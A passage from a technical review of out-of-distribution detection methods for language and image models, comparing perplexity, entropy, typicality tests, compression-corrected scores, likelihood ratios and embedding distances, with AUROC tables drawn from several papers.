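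| Source of the articles | Perplexity, 2022 (AUROC, %) | Perplexity, 2026 | Entropy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4 | 41.65 | 59.76 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 66.5 | 52.86 | 76.92 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 82.59 | 93.42 |
| SAMSum chat dialogues | 85.1 | 77.90 | 87.07 |

Both studies found a reversed ranking for CNN and the Daily Mail. The Newsroom figures differ by almost 14 points, too much to be random variation between data splits, so perplexity may also depend on how the summaries were generated.

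Although its AUROC was below 50%, perplexity did better than random scores at some thresholds. The threshold that let 95% of BBC summaries pass caught 22.2% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, while random scores would have caught 5%. Many of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries had unusually low perplexity, but a smaller group had unusually high perplexity.

Examples from Ren and colleagues show that low perplexity can have quite different causes. The model summarised both the story about the man in the creek and an article about a man who found a skull-shaped crisp in his packet as "All images are copyrighted". Wherever the line came from, a stock sentence like this can easily have low perplexity. If it were the summary in one of every thousand training examples, its total surprisal would be 6.9 nats, or about 1.4 nats per token if it has five tokens.

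A good summary can also have low perplexity. When summarising an article about the football manager Stuart McCall, the model copied a sentence about his plans for next season. Human raters gave the summary 0.8, compared with 0.2 for each of the copyright lines. Copying makes the next token easy to predict, so a detector based on perplexity may classify both the copied sentence and the copyright line as normal.

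Entropy did better on all four collections, perhaps because it uses more than the probability of the chosen token. If the model chooses a token with a probability of 0.6, the surprisal is 0.51 nats whatever the alternatives are. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If 1,000 alternatives share it equally, the entropy is 3.4 nats. The token affects a perplexity score equally in both cases, although the model is much less certain in the second.

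The translation experiment shows that overlap with the training data explains only part of the problem. In this table, overlap combines the shares of distinct words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the training data. Held-out text from the training distribution has an overlap of 8.3%.

| Domain | Overlap with training data (%) | Perplexity AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 7.7 | 39.2 |
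| News (2014) | 4.9 | 57.0 |
| Medical | 4.3 | 36.3 |
| IT | 4.0 | 34.3 |
| Koran | 2.8 | 65.7 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 | 35.9 |
| Reddit comments | 2.5 | 63.3 |

The Koran and the subtitles have the same overlap, but perplexity ranked the subtitles as more normal than usual and the Koran as somewhat unusual. The model may be confident on IT and medical texts because they contain short, standard instructions with an obvious French equivalent. Its confidence would then be correct, even though the domain is new. But the subtitle translations were among the worst in the experiment, so the model was often confident in poor output there.

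Scores based on the output's probability therefore have two problems. First, the model's probabilities can be wrong. If the probability is meant to show how well a summary fits the article, the copyright line shouldn't get a high one, because it doesn't fit at all. Second, even a correct probability of a summary given an article doesn't measure how unusual the article is. A perfect summariser would still be confident about a strange article with an obvious summary.

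A score that compares the summary with the article is better for finding bad summaries. Ren and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether each article implied its summary. Over all the rated summaries, its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.381 with human ratings, compared with 0.300 for perplexity. When used to detect unfamiliar articles, the same score reached only 44.0% on CNN and the Daily Mail.

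## High probability and typicality

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Nobody would expect to see it, because about ten of the tosses should be tails. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, so the probability of getting exactly ten tails is about 13%.

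All heads has a surprisal of 0.105 nats per toss. The long-run average for this coin is higher, at 0.325 nats. This average is the coin's entropy:

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

The typical set contains the sequences whose average surprisal is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

| −(1/n) ln p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, a typical sequence of 100 tosses has between 6 and 14 tails. Only about 4 in every 100 trillion possible sequences are typical, but together they have 87% of the probability. For 1,000 tosses and the same ε, typical sequences have more than 99.99% of the probability. The all-heads sequence is not typical at any length, because its average surprisal is 0.22 nats below the entropy, which is more than ε allows.

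If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a detector that flags only high perplexity would rate a sequence of all heads as the most normal, with a perplexity of 1.11 compared with about 1.38 for an ordinary sequence. Low perplexity therefore doesn't prove that a text is normal, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The LessWrong post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* gives the example of a gambling house where everyone cheats with dice that land on six 58% of the time. A long run of all sixes is the most probable sequence there, but it would suggest that a player was cheating more than the others.

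Language models have typical sets too. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprisal of a long text generated by a model approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions for that text. Unlike the coin's entropy, this average entropy depends on the text. Once a model is nearly certain of each next token in a loop, surprisal and entropy are both close to zero, so the loop would count as typical in this sense. To flag the loop, a detector must compare the loop's surprisal with that of ordinary reference texts.

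A model's typical set may also differ from that of human writing. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) advises against generating text directly from the typical set because of such differences.

### House numbers rated above photographs

Much of the debate about typicality concerns images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured surprisal in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. A lower value means that the model assigns an image a higher probability.

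| Training images | New images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The reversal did not occur when the model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. Images of a single colour scored best of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other types of model showed the same reversal, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token.

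Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by approximating the log-likelihood near the centre of the data. If r is the training distribution and q another distribution, the difference in average log-likelihood is roughly

E_q[ln p(x)] − E_r[ln p(x)] ≈ gᵀ(μ_q − μ_r) + ½ Tr[ C (Σ_q − Σ_r) ]

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of each distribution, g is the slope of ln p at the centre, C is the curvature of ln p there, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two image sets have similar means, so the first term is small. For a simplified version of Glow, the curvature is negative, so ln p falls away from the centre. Images that vary less stay closer to the centre and get higher likelihoods.

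In one dimension, the log-density of a bell curve with a variance of 1 has a curvature of −1. Data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 therefore have an average log-likelihood that is higher by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 nats. The house numbers vary 11% to 21% less than the CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on the colour channel. Making images greyer also raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

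The approximation is crude, and it can't be applied to tokens because they have no mean or variance. For images, however, it predicts the direction of the error from the pixel statistics alone.

### Typicality, simplicity or a bad model

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues later proposed, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that the model's typical set explains the reversal. Samples from a high-dimensional distribution rarely come from its densest region. For example, a bell curve with 3,072 independent dimensions of variance 1 is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units away. Similarly, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, although it gives real house numbers a high likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues inferred that house numbers lie in a region that is dense but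 too small for the model to sample from. If so, a detector should check whether an input is in the typical set.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, instead attribute the reversal to simplicity. They estimated an image's complexity from the size of its losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood across their datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96. In a controlled test, they replaced larger and larger blocks of random noise with their average colour, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. File size alone ranked the house numbers about as badly as likelihood did, with an AUROC of 7.7% compared with 8.3%. This explanation is compatible with typicality, since a sequence of all heads is both simple and atypical.

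Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to the model instead. They argue that nobody would expect to find an image of a house number in CIFAR-10, however many images were drawn from the same source. If the true probability of such an image is zero, a model that assigns it a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs is wrong. They admit that the premise of zero probability can't be tested.

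Such an error can be almost invisible in ordinary evaluation. Suppose there are a million equally probable normal inputs and 100 OOD inputs that should have a probability of zero. If the model moves 1% of the probability from the normal inputs to the OOD ones, each OOD input becomes about 100 times as probable as a normal one. Yet the surprisal of normal inputs rises by only 0.01 nats. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example with a larger error, in which a bell curve is the wrong shape for the data and peaks at a value highly atypical of them.

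Zhang and colleagues also object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. In the coin example, one could remove one sequence with ten tails from the set and add all heads. The new set would be the same size and have a slightly higher total probability, so neither property is a reason to prefer the original. The typical set is distinctive because its members are nearly equally probable, and it is unclear why that should matter for detection. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong, because with a known coin, all heads gets the highest probability without any estimation error.

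The success of typicality tests doesn't settle the dispute either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalised typicality test worked well in the usual experiments, and concluded that the earlier failures aren't clear evidence of a bad model. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such a test would also work if the model were wrong, because mistakenly high likelihoods are also far from the average for normal data.

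The premise that out-of-distribution inputs have zero probability is less convincing for text. Repeated sentences occasionally occur in Wikipedia, for example, and even a perfect model would give them low perplexity. If repetition never occurred in the reference distribution, that low perplexity would be an estimation error.

A typicality test can also fail with a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any score based on the true probability has the same distribution on some OOD data as on normal data. For example, suppose someone tosses the biased coin 100 times but writes down all the heads before the tails. The order is clearly unnatural, but the number of tails, and so the surprisal, has the same distribution as before. Neither perplexity nor a typicality test can detect the change better than chance, even with large batches.

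### Does the choice of coordinates matter for text?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density doesn't determine which inputs are anomalous. Their premise is that the answer shouldn't depend on the coordinates that describe an input, as long as one can convert between them without losing information. Density does depend on the coordinates. If z = f(x) in one dimension, then

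p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so x = 0.1 looks more unusual. If we record x⁴ instead, the same two points have densities of 0.62 and 50, and the order reverses. If we record x², every point has a density of 1, and a typicality test can't distinguish between them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking.

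Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real anomalies have zero density, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images gives every possible image a positive density.

Tokens are discrete, so a text has a probability rather than a density. Renumbering the tokens leaves the probability of every text unchanged, because there is no f′ to divide by. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof doesn't apply directly to discrete inputs, but suggest that arbitrary choices such as tokenisation can have a similar effect.

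Perplexity is sensitive to tokenisation because it is an average per token. Here are two invented texts:

| Text | Total surprisal (nats) | Tokens | Characters | Nats per token | Nats per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 90 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 75 | 30 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Text A is more unusual per token, while text B is more unusual per character. The total probabilities are the same in both cases, so only the choice of unit changes the ranking.

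Grouping sequences can also change which outcome is most probable. All heads is the most probable individual sequence, but if we count only the number of tails, "no tails" has a probability of 0.003% and "ten tails" has 13%. Designers of a text detector make a similar choice if they ignore capital letters or treat paraphrases as the same text. The argument therefore applies to text in a weaker form. Recoding can't change the probability of a text, but designers still have to choose the unit for the average and decide which texts count as equivalent.

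### Testing batches for typicality

The test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 compares the average surprisal of a batch of M inputs with Ĥ, the average for the training data:

T = | (1/M) Σₘ −ln p(xₘ) − Ĥ |

Ĥ can also be computed from samples generated by the model, but using the training data worked markedly better. The threshold was the value of T that 99% of many batches drawn from held-out normal data stayed below. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged when applied to Glow. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of normal batches.

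| Training images | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test fails when the two sets have nearly the same average likelihood. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of letter images, at all three batch sizes.

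The same formula works for a single input, but less reliably. Serrà and colleagues used Glow trained on CIFAR-10 to measure how far each image's log-likelihood was from the average. This raised the AUROC from 8.3% to 84.5% for house numbers but lowered it from 62.1% to 45.8% for photographs of celebrities.

Testing texts in batches could help detect repetitive text if the perplexities in a batch all deviate in the same direction. For the Numerical Reasoning pairs, a two-sided test with 5% false alarms should catch 76% of batches of ten, compared with 14% of single pairs. These estimates assume independent scores that follow bell curves with equal spread. In a batch of five Antonym and five HANS pairs, the low and high perplexities nearly cancel, so the test would catch only about 16% of such batches. It would catch a much larger share of the same pairs if it tested them one at a time.

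### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues correct for simplicity by subtracting the compressed size L(x) from the surprisal, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high value means that a general compressor encodes the input in fewer bits, relative to the model's surprisal, than it does for normal inputs. Suppose the compressor can recognise when all the heads come before the tails. It then needs fewer than 7 bits to store the number of tails, whereas the coin's model gives a surprisal of 47 bits for such a sequence with ten tails and 15 bits for all heads. The compressor makes no such saving on an ordinary sequence with scattered tails, so this score detects both kinds of unnatural sequence.

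For models trained on CIFAR-10 and a compressor called FLIF, the AUROCs were as follows. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| OOD images | Glow, surprisal (%) | Glow, S (%) | PixelCNN++, surprisal (%) | PixelCNN++, S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 2.4 | 100 | 0.6 | 100 |
| House numbers | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Celebrities | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
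| TinyImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |

The correction removes the reversal, but it helps less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10.

The score's performance depends heavily on the choice of compressor, although Serrà and colleagues describe the score as free of parameters. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, JPEG2000 was the best of the three. They suggest using whichever compressor gives the smallest file for each input, which was nearly always FLIF in their tests.

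For text, this correction doesn't help with memorised passages. A software licence has low surprisal but compresses poorly, so it would score as extremely normal.

### Comparing two models

A compressed size of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so the complexity score is also a comparison between two models. The general form compares a reference model p with a background model p₀:

R(x) = ln p₀(x) − ln p(x)

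High values mean that the background model explains the input better. For example, suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads and the rest land heads 90% of the time. If a randomly chosen coin lands heads 100 times in a row, the odds are about 38 to 1 that it has two heads. The sequence is suspicious because it is much more probable under another explanation. A comment on the LessWrong post about dice proposes a similar reading of "out of distribution".

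The likelihood ratio also avoids the problem with coordinates, because f′(x) appears in both densities and cancels. But someone must guess how anomalies are distributed, as Le Lan and Dinh note. Zhang and colleagues add that the ratio is the best possible test if the guess is right, but loses power against other kinds of anomaly.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains its background model on randomly altered copies of the normal data. The alterations are meant to destroy the meaningful content and keep general features, such as how much of a picture is empty. Both models should learn those features equally well, so the features cancel in the ratio. Serrà and colleagues quote the method's AUROCs as 99.7% for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing, and 91.2% for detecting house numbers with one trained on CIFAR-10. They note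 that the method requires training a second model and choosing two settings, the rate of alteration and the strength of a penalty on large weights.

A fine-tuned language model already has a natural background model, the pretrained model it came from. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes the ratio

R(x) = ln p_pretrained(x) − ln p_fine-tuned(x)

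Fine-tuning makes text like the reference sample more probable, so R should be negative for normal text and higher for other text. The paper reports that the ratio is effective and applies it to questions outside a question-answering system's subject.

This ratio could also help with memorised text. Suppose ordinary restaurant reviews average 3.5 nats per token under the pretrained model and 3.0 under the fine-tuned one, so R is −0.5 per token. A memorised licence might average 0.1 nats under both, so its R is 0. The licence would then look far more normal than a review by perplexity, but less normal by the ratio. A rare surname has high surprisal under both models, so it would affect the ratio much less than it affects perplexity.

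Experiments on AI-written text support the principle. When Smirnov gradually changed a score based on predictability alone into one that also accounts for how predictable a text should be, the score's bias against formal writers fell steadily to zero. But these experiments tested for AI authorship, so they don't show how well a ratio detects unfamiliar topics or sources.

### Repeated phrases under each score

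In the image experiments, the closest equivalent to a repeated phrase is an image of a single colour. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the two-sided test detected these images with an AUROC of 96.3%, and the complexity score reached 100%. The case for applying these corrections to repeated text rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

In the earlier example, a twenty-token text at 3.5 nats per token was followed by five copies of an unsuitable four-token phrase, which lowered the average surprisal to 2.48 nats. To calculate the other scores, we assume that normal texts average 3.5 nats per token, and that a compressor uses 10 nats per token for new text and 15 nats in total for the four later copies. We also assume that a background model assigns 4.0 nats per token to the original text, 4.5 to the first copy, and the same surprisal as the reference model to the later copies.

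| Score (nats per token, higher means more unusual) | Original text | With five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance from the normal average | 0 | 1.0 |
| Surprisal minus compressed length | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Ratio to the background model | −0.5 | −0.2 |

All three corrections correctly make the repetitive text look more unusual, but for different reasons. The two-sided test flags the text because its surprisal is too low. The complexity score rises because the compressor shrinks the copies far more than new text.

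Both models can predict the later copies of a repeated phrase from the first, so those copies add nothing to the log ratio. A very long loop therefore moves the average per token towards zero. A value of zero favours neither model, but the text still looks more unusual because normal texts have negative ratios.

Whether a detector flags the text depends on how much normal texts vary. If their ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of about −0.17 gives 5% false alarms. The text with five copies, at −0.20, would fall just below the threshold and not be flagged, while a long loop, with a ratio close to zero, would be. A text from an unfamiliar source might have a ratio of +0.5 and still rank as more unusual than the loop.

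The cancellation also requires that fine-tuning leave the model's tendency to copy unchanged. In MNLI pairs, the second sentence often repeats words from the first, so fine-tuning on them could strengthen copying. The fine-tuned model would then predict repeated text better than the pretrained one, and near-copies such as the Antonym pairs could again look more normal than ordinary pairs.

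## Distance between internal representations

A language model may predict a memorised software licence almost perfectly and still represent it very differently from a restaurant review. Distance-based detectors use such differences by measuring how far the model's internal vector for a text lies from its vectors for reference texts, regardless of how predictable the text is.

### From a text to a distance

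A Mahalanobis detector reduces each text to one vector z, often the average of the token vectors in the final layer. It flags the text if the squared Mahalanobis distance D² between z and the reference mean is too large. This method needs no OOD examples and leaves the model unchanged.

A single mean works poorly if the reference texts form separate groups. Suppose that the vectors of half the texts have a first coordinate near −10 and the other half near 10. The mean is 0, so a text at 0 looks perfectly normal, although no reference text is anywhere near it. Separate means for labelled classes solve this problem. Nearest-neighbour detectors solve it without labels, by measuring the distance to the k-th closest reference text:

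d(x) = ‖ z − z₍ₖ₎ ‖

Detectors usually rescale all vectors to length 1 first. This score assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it gives every direction the same weight, and the detector has to store the reference vectors.

Hofmann and colleagues applied both methods to the articles they gave their BBC-trained summariser. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those for the perplexity of the summaries.

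| Source of the articles | Perplexity of the summary (%) | Mahalanobis distance of the article (%) | Nearest-neighbour distance of the article (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 41.7 | 69.0 | 54.3 |
| Newsroom | 52.9 | 86.4 | 73.8 |
| Reddit stories | 82.6 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| SAMSum chat dialogues | 77.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 |

Both distances do better than perplexity on all four collections, and the reversal on CNN and the Daily Mail disappears. However, when the threshold is set so that 95% of BBC articles pass, the Mahalanobis distance catches only 7.8% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 22.2% for perplexity.

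### Near-perfect scores and the pairs behind them

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) make the strongest case for distance. They represented each text by the vector that RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, produces for the marker token at the start of the text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier on each ID dataset. The AUROCs below are for the Mahalanobis distance.

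| ID → OOD | Pretrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → six other datasets | 100.0 on each | 94.5 to 98.1 |
| Newsgroup posts → IMDB | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| News categories → held-out news categories | 55.0 | 87.7 |

"Near-perfect" refers to the first eight pairs. Seven of these use the same ID dataset, 20 Newsgroups, which contains posts from online discussion groups. The six datasets in the top row include film review sentences, image captions and short requests to a digital assistant, and none of them looks much like a newsgroup post. In the remaining pair, IMDB and SST-2, the texts differ greatly in length.

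Likelihood can also separate such pairs. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, the likelihood ratio between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model reached 99.8% to 99.9% on four of the newsgroup pairs, using the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The same ratio reached only 73% to 82% on held-out classes of the AG News dataset. The near-perfect scores therefore reflect the datasets more than any advantage of distance over likelihood.

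Distance does much worse when the OOD texts come from the same collection as the ID ones, as the last row of the table shows for news. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found something similar within 20 Newsgroups after leaving the Mac hardware group out of RoBERTa's training data and treating it as OOD. No detector fitted only to ID data scored above 60%, but a classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples reached 88.2%.

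Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the vectors cluster. Pretrained RoBERTa puts texts from each source in their own cluster, so texts from a new source are far from the ID data, but texts on a new topic from a familiar source are not. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class, and texts from other sources can fall between them. With one form of fine-tuning, the AUROC for newsgroup posts against RTE fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

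### What fine-tuning adds and removes

An operator usually needs a fine-tuned model anyway, because a pretrained one can't do the classification task. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much fine-tuning harms detection. It uses four dataset pairs with a background shift (film reviews of different lengths, and toxic comments from Twitter and Wikipedia) and four with held-out classes of news or user requests. The table gives average AUROCs.

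| Score | Background shift (%) | Held-out classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Confidence | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained | 92.7 | 78.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 89.5 |

With the right model, distance detects either kind of shift better than both perplexity and confidence. But choosing that model requires knowing in advance which kind of shift will occur.

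Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that are irrelevant to the labels but useful for recognising a new source. They tested the vectors repeatedly while RoBERTa learnt to classify SST-2 sentences. Simple classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length from the vectors, or whether its word order had been disturbed, as detection of IMDB reviews also became worse. This is a correlation, but methods that keep the fine-tuned model closer to the pretrained one also improved detection somewhat, which supports the explanation.

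Their remedy, GNOME, averages the distances from both models after putting them on a common scale:

G(x) = ½ · [ (D₁² − m₁)/s₁ + (D₂² − m₂)/s₂ ]

D₁² is the squared distance under the pretrained model, and D₂² is the one under the fine-tuned model. For each distance, m and s are the mean and standard deviation over held-out ID texts.

Suppose that, for normal texts, D₁² from the pretrained model has a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 50, while D₂² from the fine-tuned model has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. A text with distances of 720 and 60 is ordinary for the pretrained model but 8 standard deviations above the mean for the fine-tuned one. If the two distances vary independently, their plain average would be only about 1.2 standard deviations above its mean, because the pretrained distance dominates the average. The GNOME score would be nearly 6 standard deviations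 above its mean.

When 95% of ID texts pass, GNOME lets through 36.9% of OOD texts under background shift and 36.1% under held-out classes. The pretrained distance alone lets through 29.9% and 70.7%, and the fine-tuned distance 81.0% and 33.9%. GNOME is therefore slightly worse than the better of the two distances in each setting and far better than the worse one. GNOME's figures are averages, and its results vary widely between dataset pairs. It misses less than 0.1% of OOD texts on one pair of film review datasets but 53% and 86% on the two pairs of toxic comment datasets.

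GNOME accepted 44.9% of OOD texts as in-distribution on average with the large version of RoBERTa, compared with 36.5% with the base version.

### A farther group that scores as more normal

Saghir found that distance can also rank OOD texts as closer to the reference data than in-distribution texts. The experiment used nine features of how Qwen3-0.6B's vectors change from layer to layer, with ordinary tweets as the reference and hateful tweets as OOD. On new tweets matched for length, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 64.4%, while the Mahalanobis distance computed from the same features reached only 44.4%. For toxic messages to chatbots, the figures were 65.6% and 45.7%.

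The features therefore contain some information about which tweets are hateful, but the distance score loses it. A flexible classifier given only the distance reached 54.7% on the tweets, so most of the information must lie in each vector's direction from the mean, which a distance discards.

To see how the ranking can reverse, take any group of texts with mean vector ν and covariance matrix C. Let μ be the reference mean and P the inverse of the reference covariance matrix. The difference between a text and the reference mean has two parts:

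z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ)

Squaring this and averaging over the group gives a cross term, which is zero because deviations from a group's own mean average to zero. What remains is

average D² = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + Tr(P C)

The ν − μ term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference mean, and Tr(P C) measures the group's spread around its own centre. An OOD group with a more distant centre can still have a smaller average distance if its members lie close together.

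Here is an invented example with a single coordinate, a reference mean of 0 and no rescaling:

| Group | Positions | Centre term | Spread term | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| OOD | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Ranking the eight texts by distance gives an AUROC of 25%. Ranking them by position, as a linear classifier could after seeing labelled examples, gives 62.5%.

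Saghir's measurements show the same pattern for hateful tweets and toxic messages. In the next table, a positive difference means the value is larger for the OOD group. The last column shows the result of an artificial test in which Saghir moved every OOD vector towards or away from its group's centre until both groups had the same spread.

| OOD texts | Difference in centre term | Difference in spread term | AUROC (%) | AUROC with equal spread (%) |
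|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | +0.38 | −2.08 | 44.4 | 54.5 |
| Toxic chatbot messages | +0.73 | −2.44 | 45.7 | 57.2 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 74.2 | 63.6 |

Equalizing the spread improved the ranking for hateful tweets and toxic messages, but it made spam harder to detect because its wide spread had been helping. The change for jailbreaks could be due to chance, since only 18 texts of each kind remained after matching. The adjustment also needs labels showing which texts are OOD, so a deployed detector couldn't use it.

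A larger average distance doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, equalising the spread gave toxic comments the larger average squared distance, but the AUROC was only 48.8%. AUROC is based on comparisons between individual texts, and a few very distant texts can raise the average without changing many of those comparisons.

The reversal recurs on some datasets but is not general. With all settings fixed beforehand, Saghir replicated it on toxic comments in Civil Comments (46.7%, with a 95% interval of 44.8% to 48.7%) and on ironic tweets (43.5%). A nearest-neighbour score on the same features also reversed for irony. But ten earlier evaluations showed no further significant reversal. Five were clearly above 50%, including two with held-out topics, and five were inconclusive. The result for toxic chatbot messages is also uncertain because its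 interval, 37% to 54%, includes 50%.

Saghir doesn't explain why some OOD groups have less spread. One possible reason is that the reference is a broad category, such as all tweets that aren't hateful, while the OOD group is narrower.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that such failures have no simple fix, because the detectors answer the wrong question. An operator wants to know how likely it is that an input came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

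p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [ p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) ] · [ p(OOD) / p(ID) ]

A detector fitted only to normal data has no estimate of p(x | OOD).

Distance-based detection can fail because the model may not have learnt the features that distinguish OOD inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then used dogs as the OOD inputs. The vectors for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, so the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

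Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Suppose that a vector has 100 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that OOD texts differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. A distance based on that coordinate alone has an AUROC of 97%. Using all 100 coordinates reduces the AUROC to about 67%, because the other 99 add random variation.

In experiments with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using OOD examples to choose the best directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the OOD data will be.

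Describing the normal data more accurately may not help either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. Detection of new but similar classes steadily improved, even though the normal images were described less accurately.

They also tried the usual remedies, but adding the Mahalanobis distance to confidence gave no consistent benefit. Larger models with more training data did better, but even with the largest, the best detector did worse than a classifier trained on OOD examples. An extra "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the later OOD inputs.

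The argument is a convincing case against a universal detector, and it agrees with the impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues. It is weaker as a prediction about text, because all the experiments on features use images and the one language experiment tests only scores based on a classifier's output. For that experiment, the paper's text gives the share of QNLI examples that passed as more than 92%, but the detailed results put it at 83% to 88%.

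Pretrained language models are also less likely to discard features than a classifier of three kinds of object, because predicting varied text requires information about topic, style and format. The results for pretrained RoBERTa are consistent with this, and Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally helps. Irrelevant features are still a problem, however, because a pretrained model represents far more features than any particular deployment needs.

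Balachandran's paper partly answers this argument, though it presents its findings as complementary, by showing that some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. In a benchmark of scanned documents, the classifier had been trained on the "OOD" class, and examples of that class were still in the reference sample. The Mahalanobis distance scored 55.5%, which rose to 93.7% after Balachandran removed the class from the training data and the reference sample and retrained the model.

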